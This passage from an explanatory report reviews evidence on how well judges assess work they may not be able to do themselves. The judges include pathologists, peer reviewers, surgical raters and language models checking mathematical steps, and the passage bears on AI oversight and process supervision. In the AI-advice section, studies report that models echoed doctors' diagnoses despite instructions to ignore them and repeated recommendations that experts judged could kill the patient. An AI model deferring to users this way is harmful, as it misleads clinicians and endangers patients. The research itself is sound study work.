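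Doctors may also hide some of their disagreements. Jahanzeb describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists, in which doctors giving second opinions said they avoided reporting minor differences to protect their relationship with the referring doctor.

### Biopsies with an expert answer

Pathologists diagnose disease from tissue samples, and dozens of them can look at the same slide. Joann Elmore and colleagues used this to test pathologists on breast biopsies. According to *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, three experienced pathologists interpreted 240 biopsies separately, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each. Other pathologists each read a set of 60.

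In *Progress in Medicine* (2015), Andrew Beck of Harvard Medical School summarises the results as 96% agreement for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer).

Pathologists also often disagree with their own earlier diagnoses of atypia. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who reread the same biopsies after six months repeated their diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer and 53% of the time for atypia. A pathologist who changes nearly half of their atypia diagnoses cannot consistently agree with an expert panel.

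If such errors were random, taking a vote would remove many of them. Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) tested this with skin biopsies in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*. In the study, 187 pathologists each sorted 48 slides into five categories, from harmless moles to the thicker invasive melanomas. Three experts had again agreed on reference diagnoses. The researchers combined the pathologists' readings as if every first reader had asked for a second opinion, and for a third whenever the first two differed. The final diagnosis was the one two readers chose or, if all three differed, the middle one.

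| Diagnosis compared with the experts' | One pathologist | Second opinion on every slide |
|---|---|---|
| Too severe | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Not severe enough | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| Wrong in either direction | 47.9% | 44.8% |

Voting halved the number of diagnoses that were too severe but did not reduce the number that were too mild. A vote corrects one reader's error only if most of the others don't make the same error on that slide. (The experts may also have been quicker than most pathologists to call a slide serious, in which case some of these "errors" are differences in standards.) Special training made more difference. For severely abnormal moles and the earliest melanomas, general pathologists working alone disagreed with the experts 67.1% of the time, compared with 48.1% for those trained in skin pathology. The test deliberately included many cases from the harder categories, so error rates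 in ordinary practice should be lower.

The pathologists had some idea of when they needed help. They wanted a second opinion on 43% of the slides. Getting one for only those slides reduced the error rate to 45.5%, which achieved most of the improvement that came from getting one for every slide.

Checking only the slides that the first reader had put in the most severe category did not help overall. For the thicker melanomas, it raised the error rate from 27.9% to 33.6%, because the extra readers could overturn a correct diagnosis but never saw the melanomas that the first reader had missed. Similarly, any system that reviews only flagged steps can reduce the false alarm rate but cannot raise the catch rate.

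### Reviewing a colleague's decisions

Peer review of care is closer to judging single steps. A doctor reads a patient's records and decides whether another doctor acted properly. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites two analyses of agreement between reviewers. A meta-analysis by Goldman found an average weighted kappa of 0.31, where the weighting gives partial credit for near agreement. In a review by Lilford and colleagues, kappas ranged from 0.32 to 0.70.

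*Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* had 30 physicians rate 319 cases and found an overall kappa of 0.28. Some pairs agreed fairly well, with kappas of up to 0.62, while others agreed slightly less than chance would predict. Neither years of experience nor previous peer-review practice had a clear effect on physicians' ratings.

Reviewers seem to find steps harder to judge than results. In *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), which used the records of 313 frail older adults, reviewers agreed less about the process of care than about its outcomes, and no measure of process had a reliability above 0.40. One likely reason is that records show whether a patient got worse, but a reviewer judging a decision has to imagine what else the doctor could have done.

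Rubin (1992) examined an American peer review organisation, one of the bodies that officially checked the quality of care. Measured against the study's own verdicts, the organisation's catch rate was 11% and its false alarm rate 5%. Its initial screen passed 67% of the records that the study judged substandard, and the organisation judged only a third of those that failed the screen to be substandard. The study's verdicts were also opinions, so some of these misses are debatable.

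Reviews of this kind can still produce fairly stable averages. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer (2001) had physicians judge whether better care would have prevented deaths in hospital, and estimated that it would have prevented about 6% of them. A commentary published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) noted that this was close to the 8% in an earlier study. Random disagreements about particular deaths can cancel out in an average, as a chess program's errors do over many moves, but any bias the reviewers share will remain. The commentary suggested that many of the reviewers wanted to show that preventable deaths were rarer than people said. Even a correct average would not show which deaths were preventable.

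*Health Care Quality* reports a study in which nurses and physicians reviewed the same records. The two groups agreed fairly or moderately well about whether there had been complications, but only a little more than chance about the quality of care. Nurses are not trained to do a physician's whole job, so the study comes closer to testing judges who could not do the task. The low agreement doesn't show that the nurses judged badly, because physicians often disagree with one another about the same question, and there was no independent answer to check either group against.

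### Knowing how the case ended

Peer reviewers often know what happened to the patient, which exposes them to outcome bias, like the chess annotators who know that Byrne lost. Caplan, Posner and Cheney measured this bias in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991). They took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had injured a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions at random between two sets, and 112 anaesthesiologists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

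The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. The effect was statistically clear in 15 of the 21 cases.

A bad result can be evidence of a bad decision if the reviewer doesn't know everything that happened. Suppose 20% of decisions are bad, and that bad decisions cause an injury 30% of the time and good ones 10% of the time. Then 43% of the decisions that end in injury are bad, so a reviewer who knows only that the patient was injured has good reason to be more suspicious of the decision.

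That can't explain the experiments of Baron and Hershey (1988), whose participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. They still rated the thinking behind medical decisions and gambles as better when things turned out well. In the gambles, they also rated it as better when the option the person had turned down did badly. The participants the researchers asked said outcomes should not affect their ratings.

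A judge who knows the result therefore tends to flag too many steps in failed attempts and too few in successful ones. If a developer trains a model on those judgments, process supervision becomes partly outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues' labellers knew the correct final answers, but they were probably less prone to this bias than the anaesthesiologists, because the rules of algebra determine whether a line is valid.

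AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, advises against telling reviewers the outcome when they classify diagnostic mistakes. This is hard to do if the harm prompted the review.

### Seeing the first opinion

Knowing another doctor's opinion can also sway a doctor's judgment. HPN's *Potential dangers of first diagnoses* (2022) reports a test of this by Elmore and colleagues, with 149 pathologists and skin biopsies from 90 patients. The pathologists read a set of slides and, more than a year later, read the same slides again without knowing it. For a random selection, the researchers supplied another pathologist's diagnosis, which was always either more or less severe than the reader's first diagnosis.

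The pathologists tended to move towards the diagnosis they saw, even when their original one had been correct. So did those who had said that first opinions did not influence them at all. Elmore concluded that doctors should not see the first opinion if the aim is an independent second opinion.

Some groups of doctors are easier to sway than others. Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012), in *Do First Opinions Affect Second Opinions?*, gave 332 Israeli physicians eight imaginary cases. The odds that orthopaedic surgeons chose a more invasive treatment were about 1.4 times as high if they read that another doctor had suggested it. Neurologists showed no clear effect, and experience made no difference in either group.

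A second opinion is much less useful if the second doctor defers to the first. Suppose each of two doctors misses a cancer 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If the second doctor adopts the first one's view in half of all cases, both miss it 12% of the time. The first opinion may still contain useful information, so the second doctor can read it after recording their own.

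### When one of the opinions comes from AI

Doctors can be just as easily swayed by advice they believe comes from a computer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a rating supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the rating was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
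|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists performed almost as well as the most experienced when they were given correct advice. Their weaker judgment became apparent only when the advice was wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists.

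Wrong advice from AI can mislead even doctors who have been taught about AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those who received advice with serious errors inserted scored significantly lower than those whose advice had no errors.

Doctors can also fail to take good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did very well alone. The Lebanese chess players had a similar problem, and would have done better to copy their strong adviser.

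Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its answer with the doctor's and criticise both. Seventy doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Some saw the model's answer before giving their own. The others answered first, then consulted the model and could revise their answers.

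Doctors scored 75% on average without the model, 82% with it as a second opinion and 85% with it as a first opinion. The difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who used it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second opinion raised the doctor's score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

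The doctor's answers also influenced the model. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. When the model had already seen the doctor's three diagnoses, its own list included all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not, although it had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who reads such a list may mistake it for independent support, even though the model has partly repeated what the doctor told it.

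Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a doctor's notes affected AI diagnoses on 61 difficult published cases, using eight models in 21 configurations. When the notes included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it more often than they did alone, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain presumably came from copying. When the notes left the correct diagnosis out, the models listed it 5.4 points less often than they did alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting showed no drop.

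The misleading notes also included some recommendations that expert reviewers thought could kill the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these and Gemini 3 Pro 11%. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times per case and found that keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs cut the average from 32.1% to 5.3%.

A simpler precaution is to have the doctor and the model each record an answer before either receives the other's. Everett and colleagues' trial did not test this, because in one group the doctor saw the model's answer first, and in the other the model received the doctor's answer first.

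## Rating surgery and clinical examinations part by part

When two doctors disagree about a case, often nobody can tell which was right. Judgments of surgery are easier to check, because cameras record many operations and hospitals record patients' outcomes. Researchers ask people to score the recordings, often in short clips, and compare the scores with experts' scores or with the outcomes.

On many of the rating scales, raters give marks from 1 to 5 for general qualities, such as how gently the surgeon handles tissue and how well the two hands work together. Other scales follow the steps of one particular operation. In *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues (2023) counted 41 rating tools in 55 studies of laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery alone.

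### Raters who cannot operate

In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (2023), Olsen, Konge and colleagues asked 149 Danish volunteers to rate surgeons removing a simulated prostate. Of the 15 surgeons, five had never operated with a robot, five had used one for other operations, and five regularly used one for this operation. Each surgeon did three parts of the operation, and the researchers kept a video of the first five minutes of each part, for a total of 45 videos. Each volunteer read an explanation of the scale and the anatomy, then rated ten videos. Two surgeons who perform the operation rated all 45.

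Reliability, which is 1 when raters agree completely about how the videos differ and 0 when they don't agree at all, was 0.29 for the volunteers and 0.61 for the two surgeons. The volunteers' scores separated the novices from the most experienced group in only one of the three parts. After each video, the volunteers said whether they would trust this doctor to perform robotic surgery on them. They said yes 49% of the time for the novices and 52% of the time for the most experienced group. The 25 volunteers with a health care background, such as nurses and care workers, gave scores slightly further from the surgeons' scores than the other volunteers did.

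The comparison favoured the surgeons in two ways. Unlike the volunteers, they had practised on other videos until they agreed on how to score. The researchers also added up the surgeons' scores for the three parts, which cancels some of the random error, but analysed the volunteers' scores one part at a time. Even so, the two surgeons could not clearly tell the middle group from either of the others.

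People who favour crowd ratings hope that numbers will make up for poor individual judgment. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Each video had about 33 lay ratings. If 0.29 is the reliability of a single volunteer's ratings, the average of 33 has a reliability of 0.93, so another 33 volunteers would give the videos nearly the same average scores. But averaging would not remove any bias the volunteers shared, such as a preference for videos with little blood.

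Earlier studies found that crowds could pick out the best and worst performers. Olsen and colleagues point out that these studies mostly used basic exercises, such as moving pegs with the instruments, and compared groups with very different skill levels. They also mention a study of real prostate operations in which a crowd saw differences between surgeons.

A second study, *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023), examined a harder operation, the removal of part of the oesophagus through small incisions. The researchers divided recordings of eight operations into 64 clips, and more than 30 paid laypeople and two experts rated each clip on four general qualities. The laypeople finished in less than two days, while the experts took three and a half months.

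The researchers had listed 36 correlations they would expect if the ratings measured skill. Some were with the team's experience, blood loss and the length of the operation, and the rest were with the experts' scores on a more detailed scale. The researchers required 75% of the correlations (27) to fall in the expected range, but only 5 did for the crowd's ratings and 20 for the experts'. Agreement between the crowd and the experts was at most 0.42, where 1 is perfect.

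These totals make the experts' advantage look clearer than it is. The same two experts gave both the general and the detailed scores for each operation, and 16 of their 20 successes came from comparing those two sets of scores. In comparisons with experience, blood loss and operating time, the experts had 4 successes out of 18 and the crowd had 5. But four of the experts' failures were correlations with blood loss that were stronger than the researchers had expected. The experts' total scores had a correlation of −0.81 with blood loss, compared with −0.39 for the crowd's. All these figures are rough because there were only eight operations.

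Scrub nurses, who hand surgeons their instruments, cannot perform the operations either, but they have watched many of them. In *Validity, reliability and support for implementation of independence-scaled procedural assessment* (Kramp, van Det and colleagues, 2015), six scrub nurses, seven surgeons and three senior trainees rated videos of three other trainees removing a gallbladder. The trainees in the videos had done 3, 9 and 27 of these operations. Each nurse had assisted at 50 or more, perhaps enough to acquire the interactional expertise that Collins and Evans describe.

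The nurses put the three trainees in the same order as the surgeons did. On a scale that scored each step by how much help the trainee needed, the surgeons' median marks were 22, 66 and 85 out of 100, and the nurses' were 22, 59 and 74. Reliability on this scale was 0.84 among the surgeons and 0.87 among the nurses. On two general scales, the nurses agreed with one another more than the surgeons did.

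This is the best result for people who can't do the work, but the test was easy. It used only three videos, of trainees with very different experience, and everyone watched them in the same order. Subtitles also showed what the supervising surgeon said and when the supervisor took over, so a nurse could have picked up the supervisor's opinion. Reliability fell to about 0.5 in both groups for the most difficult step, freeing the gallbladder's duct and artery from the surrounding tissue before cutting them.

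### Agreeing with experts and predicting results

A rater who agrees with experts may still predict patients' outcomes poorly, because the experts' own scores may not predict them well. Other measures can predict outcomes without matching any expert's scores. *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026) examined 164 patients who had complex robotic operations on organs such as the stomach, liver and pancreas. At least two trained experts had scored a video of each operation. Their scores had no clear link with the odds of a complication. Operating time was a better predictor, with the odds rising by about half for every extra hour, perhaps because harder operations take longer.

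That result does not show that skill is unimportant. Most of the scores were within a point of 20 on a scale from 5 to 25, so there was little variation to link to complications. The analysis also adjusted for the length of the operation. If skilled surgeons avoid complications partly by working faster, this adjustment would hide some of their advantage.

*Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) provides the best-known evidence that ratings can predict results. Twenty surgeons in Michigan each sent in one video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8 out of 5. The researchers compared these ratings with the records of 10,343 patients, allowing for how ill the patients had been.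 Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5% had complications, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter.

One video, chosen by the surgeon, revealed a surprising amount about hundreds of other operations. But each quarter contained only five surgeons, and the top five also operated far more often, so frequent practice or a hospital team used to the operation could explain some of their better results.

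Two later studies used ratings of bypass videos from what appear to be the same 20 surgeons. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* (Scally, Varban and colleagues, 2016) looked at patients a year after the bypass. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) looked at how the surgeons did in a different operation, sleeve gastrectomy, which removes most of the stomach.

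| Result | Lowest-rated quarter | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications after bypass | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths after bypass | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Excess weight lost one year after bypass | 68.5% | 67.2% |
| Diabetes resolved one year after bypass | 78.8% | 72.8% |
| Complications after sleeve gastrectomy | 5.5% | 5.7% |

The ratings predicted early complications of the operation in the video, but not patients' weight loss or the same surgeons' results in the other operation. A letter to the journal, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), had warned that the finding might not hold for other operations, because surgeons do a bypass in a fairly standard way.

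Rating videos of the sleeve operation itself gave mixed results. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) found no clear link between ratings of videos from 25 surgeons and the overall complication rate, but the top quarter had fewer repeat operations (0.24% compared with 0.92%) and less bleeding. In *Peer Assessment of Operative Videos with Sleeve Gastrectomy*, surgeons rated how close each performer's technique came to the best available. The complication rate was 1.54% for the top quarter and 2.75% for the bottom quarter.

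Outside obesity surgery, the ratings have had some success in predicting patient outcomes. Grüter and colleagues include a study of 17 surgeons who removed part of the colon, in which complication rates were 15.5% for the top-rated quarter of surgeons and 20.6% for the bottom quarter. *Surgical Technical Skill and Long-Term Survival After Surgery for Colon Cancer* (Stenger, 2020) reports that patients of higher-rated surgeons also lived longer.

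Of the 12 studies in the review that compared ratings with patients' results, 11 found a positive link. That count is generous because it includes the 2019 sleeve study, which found a link with some complications but not with the overall rate. The review counted only the study by Scally and colleagues as negative.

### Does a good step cause a good result?

A rating of one step can predict the overall result even if that step contributes little to it. In *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024) divided operations to remove kidney tumours into six steps. Twenty-four surgeons gave 383 ratings to clips of single steps, and the researchers compared the scores of ten operating surgeons with their patients' results. Each extra point in a surgeon's average score was associated with a 5.7-percentage-point lower rate of hospital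 readmission and an 8.2-point lower rate of cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue, a sign that some of the tumour may remain.

Wang and colleagues note that some steps were linked with results they seem unable to affect. For instance, how neatly a surgeon separates the kidney from the structures around it may not directly affect whether tumour remains. They suggest that the score for such a step reflects the surgeon's general skill. If so, the score identifies good surgeons but doesn't measure the step's contribution to the result, and improving that step alone might not help the patient.

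Higher scores were associated with worse results on one measure. Surgeons usually clamp the kidney's artery while they cut, and doing this for too long can damage the kidney. Each extra point in the average score was associated with a 9.4-point higher rate of clamping for more than 30 minutes. The researchers suggest that the best surgeons get the hardest cases. Similarly, the best code reviewers may get the hardest changes.

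### Checklists and overall ratings

Medical schools often test students with an *objective structured clinical examination*, or OSCE, in which students examine actors playing patients or carry out short procedures. An examiner may tick items on a checklist, such as "asks about previous illnesses", or give an overall rating. A checklist seems fairer, and it is easier to use because the examiner only has to notice whether the student did each item.

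Brian Hodges and colleagues tested checklists on people with different amounts of experience in *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (1999). Fourteen medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 qualified family doctors each interviewed two actors for 15 minutes. The qualified doctors got the best overall ratings but scored significantly lower than both other groups on the checklists.

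The usual explanation is that experts skip questions that novices need. Suppose a checklist has 20 questions. A student who is unsure what is wrong asks 16 of them and scores 80%. An experienced doctor recognises the likely illness after three answers, asks six more questions to rule out the alternatives, and scores 45%. This doctor would have gained almost nothing from the other 11 questions, having already guessed the answers or not needing them. The checklist still gives a point for each question, regardless of who asks it.

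The experiment does not prove that the doctors who skipped questions were right to do so. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they reached the correct diagnosis, so the qualified doctors may just have been less thorough. The examiners may also have given higher overall ratings to people who seemed confident and senior.

*Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales* (1998), by Glenn Regehr and colleagues, compared the two methods in an examination of surgical trainees. The experts' overall ratings were more consistent from one task to the next than the checklist scores, and they better reflected the trainees' level of training. Having examiners fill in a checklist as well did not improve their overall ratings. These examiners were surgeons, so the result doesn't show that someone who can't operate should give overall ratings. The lay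 volunteers who rated the prostate videos did badly with a scale of that kind.

Later research has been more favorable to checklists. *A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists Versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-Based Assessment* (Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues, 2015) covered 45 studies that used both checklists and overall ratings. Examiners agreed about equally with either method, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for overall ratings, and the two scores had an average correlation of 0.76. Checklists also distinguished between trainees better than earlier work had suggested. Overall ratings were still more consistent across tasks, and Ilgen and colleagues concluded that they may capture finer points of expertise.

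Some of the trouble with checklists comes from the items people put on them. In a study of 155 medical students, the medical educator Rachel Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) cut checklists of about 20 items down to the ones that help a doctor decide between the likely diagnoses. They found better evidence for the short lists than for the full ones as measures of ability. Examiners need no extra skill to use a short list, but the people who write it have to know which questions matter.

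Surgical scales that grade each step, rather than just ticking it off, have done well in some tests. In the gallbladder study, surgeons could clearly distinguish the second trainee from the third with the step-by-step scale, but not with the two general scales. In *A New Procedure-Based Assessment of Operative Skills in Gastric Bypass Surgery*, however, the gap between intermediate surgeons and experts was smaller on a step-by-step scale (averages of 3.70 and 3.90) than on a general scale (2.86 and 3.44).

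### What a clip can show

Much of a surgeon's skill is visible in how the instruments move. In *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill*, Wan, Peven and colleagues (2024) trained programs on 99 videos of one step in cataract surgery and guided some of the programs to focus near the tips of the instruments. Given one video an expert had rated as skilled and one rated as unskilled, the best program would score the skilled one higher about 88% of the time. It had no information about the patient or the rest of the operation.

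Outsiders can probably see some of the same things, such as shaky movements, repeated attempts and rough handling, at least when the task is simple or the performers differ greatly. In a complex operation, they may not know which movements to expect, or whether a pause means the surgeon is lost or is checking for a hidden artery.

Even experts can have trouble judging whether a well-executed step was the best choice. In one study from Grüter and colleagues' review, surgeons rated how well their peers performed particular parts of the sleeve operation. High ratings for completely freeing the upper part of the stomach were associated with less bleeding (1.0% of patients compared with 2.1%) but more leaks from the stomach (0.16% compared with 0.05%). The raters could see how completely the surgeon had freed the stomach, but detecting the trade-off required the records of thousands of patients.

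Most of these scales also don't assess whether the patient needed the operation. A surgeon who neatly removes a healthy gallbladder from someone whose pain comes from a stomach ulcer could get full marks for every step. To notice the mistake, a judge would need the patient's history and test results, and enough medical training to interpret them.

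## Language models judging steps of problems they cannot solve

With language models, researchers can choose the judge, the performer and the problem separately and run every combination thousands of times. A model that judges a solution in a separate session also has no memory of its own attempt at the problem. Researchers who study surgeons or programmers have to work with the judges and performers available, and they cannot have an untrained rater attempt an operation to test whether the rater could do it.

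### Changing one thing at a time

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models of widely varying size both as performers and as judges. The 4,444 problems came from 12 existing tests of mathematics, college-level knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model tried every problem 64 times. Its share of correct attempts measured how well it could solve the problem, and the average share over all 15 models measured how hard the problem was.

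Every model then judged samples of the answers without seeing the correct answer. It wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict on each whole answer, not on single steps. An answer counted as correct if its final result was right, even with a mistake in the reasoning. The catch rate here is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it rejected.

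On easier problems, the judges raised fewer false alarms, but most did not consistently catch more errors. Zhou and colleagues noticed that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem, the judge's own answer is often wrong, so it rejects a correct one. This kind of mistake appeared in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms on hard problems.

A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own, which is about half of the wrong answers if performers choose evenly between the two wrong options. On the hardest verbal reasoning questions, the judges scored below chance.

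The share of errors a judge caught depended heavily on which model had made them. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a strong one, Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop doesn't come from giving strong models harder problems. Weak models' wrong answers more often contained contradictions or bad arithmetic, or stopped without a result, while strong models' wrong answers tended to follow consistently from one early mistake, such as a missed case.

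A judge helps most when the performer has modest ability. On 181 fairly easy mathematical problems, the larger of two Gemma 2 models from Google was right 10.3 percentage points more often than the smaller. After GPT-4o removed the answers it considered wrong, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

Better solvers were also better judges on the whole. The researchers scored judging by averaging the catch rate and the share of right answers accepted, so a coin toss scores 50%. The link between solving and judging changed with the difficulty of the problems:

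| Average success rate on the problems | Link between solving and judging | Example from mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100% (easy) | Solving no longer separates the good judges from the rest | Two models solved nearly everything, but their judging scores differed by about 10 points |
| 40–50% (medium) | Close to a straight line | Correlation above 0.9 |
| 20–30% (hard) | Better solving brings little improvement | One model solved about 60% and another 40%, and both scored about 70% as judges |

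Zhou and colleagues think a model must solve hard problems fairly reliably before it can get any better at judging them. No model in the study was good enough to test this, so the threshold remains a conjecture.

### Steps in olympiad solutions

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judgments of single steps in mathematical solutions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests. Most of the problems had no short final answer that a judge could compare with its own. Fifty-two people, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, labelled the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review.

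The labellers counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error, even if the step followed logically from that error. They also marked down steps without enough justification. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but a much smaller share of solutions had no wrong steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right and produced only 4 flawless solutions out of 72.

Pandit and colleagues then tried 29 models as judges.

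| Judge | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 1.6% |

The weak judges accepted nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B flagged bad steps six times as often as good ones, so it was not guessing, but it still accepted nine in ten bad steps. The judges' ranking roughly followed their ability in mathematics. One middling judge accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere.

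Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, did very well on *ProcessBench*, with a score of 78.3, but scored only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. The task is to name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. ProcessBench, the older test, uses solutions from weaker models. Its problems range from school exercises to olympiads, and only about a tenth lack a short final answer. Hard2Verify changed the problems, the models solving them and the standard of proof, so we can't tell which change lowered the score most.

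### Checking better than solving

Pandit and colleagues also had the three performers judge their own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving.

The comparison is an easy test, however. If 6 of the 10 steps in a solution are right, a judge who passes all 10 without reading them agrees with the experts on 6, which equals the performer's score. Catching one of the four bad steps, with no false alarms, raises the judge's score to 7. A model therefore judges its own work "better than it solves" whenever it flags more bad steps than good ones. It can do that and still miss most of its errors, so this finding is consistent with the poor catch rates.

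Verdicts on whole solutions give better evidence of a gap between judging and solving. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flawless solution only about 6% of the time. When it judged all three models' solutions, it found fault with 59% of the flawed ones and only 2% of the flawless ones. Rejecting a flawed solution counted as correct even if the model objected to the wrong step. So a model that can rarely write a flawless solution can still have real skill at judging solutions, though this one missed many flawed ones.

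### Problems a model solved and problems it failed

Models that solve more problems might judge steps better only because they are better at everything. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) therefore compares each model's verdicts on problems it solved with its verdicts on problems it failed. The study used 800 *ProcessBench* items, half of them grade-school word problems and half from a harder set called MATH. GPT-4 and GPT-5 tried to solve each problem and, separately, to find the first wrong step in the solution supplied with it. On the harder half, GPT-5 gave the right verdict for 70.5% of the problems it had solved and 24.6% of those it had failed. For GPT-4, the figures were 61.5% and 23.0%.

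When a solution contained an error, the models named the right step no more than 10% of the time. One weakness of the study is that some of these failures may be miscounting. For example, one solution for the tangent of 315° wrongly stated that the sine is positive in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 explained the mistake correctly but called it step 3. It was step 2 in the test, which numbers steps from zero.

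The study also reports that GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the harder problems, barely more than GPT-4. That is hard to believe, because Pandit and colleagues mention that GPT-5 Pro scored over 96% on AIME, a more difficult contest. The method of marking the final answers may have been flawed.

The difference in the main comparison could also come from the share of error-free solutions in each group. On the harder half, GPT-5 was right about 87.4% of the error-free solutions and 7.4% of the faulty ones. Suppose 79% of the solutions to problems it had solved were error-free, compared with 21% of the others. Those accuracy rates would produce almost the whole difference, even if solving a problem did not help GPT-5 judge it. Easy problems probably do have fewer faulty solutions, so this may explain at least part of the difference.

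*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer and firmer evidence, though it compares different models. The researchers asked 11 models to prove 31 theorems at the level of doctoral entrance or qualifying exams, and to judge 91 expert-graded proofs of the same theorems. A model got credit for catching a bad proof only if it also gave a sound reason.

| Model | Own proofs correct | Bad proofs caught | Good proofs misjudged |
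|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 62% | 64% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 47% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 63% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 58% | 18% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 32% | 4% |

Across all 11 models, the ability to prove theorems had a rank correlation of 0.78 with catching bad proofs, but −0.49 with recognising good ones. The two nearly cancelled out, so proving ability had a correlation of only 0.21 with the overall judging score. These numbers are rough because they come from few models and theorems. The researchers also picked proofs that were hard for another model to judge, so ordinary proofs should be easier.

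The bottom row is direct evidence on whether a judge needs to be able to do the task. gpt-oss-120b almost never proved these theorems, yet it caught a third of the bad proofs for a sound reason and rejected few good ones. GPT-5.5, in the top row, lost much of its advantage by being too strict. In the full set of 888 proofs, it rejected 95 valid ones. The researchers attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as an error.

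### How strict a judge is

A judge's catch rate depends on strictness as well as skill. Two judges that identify the same problems in a proof may give different verdicts because one rates the problems as less serious.

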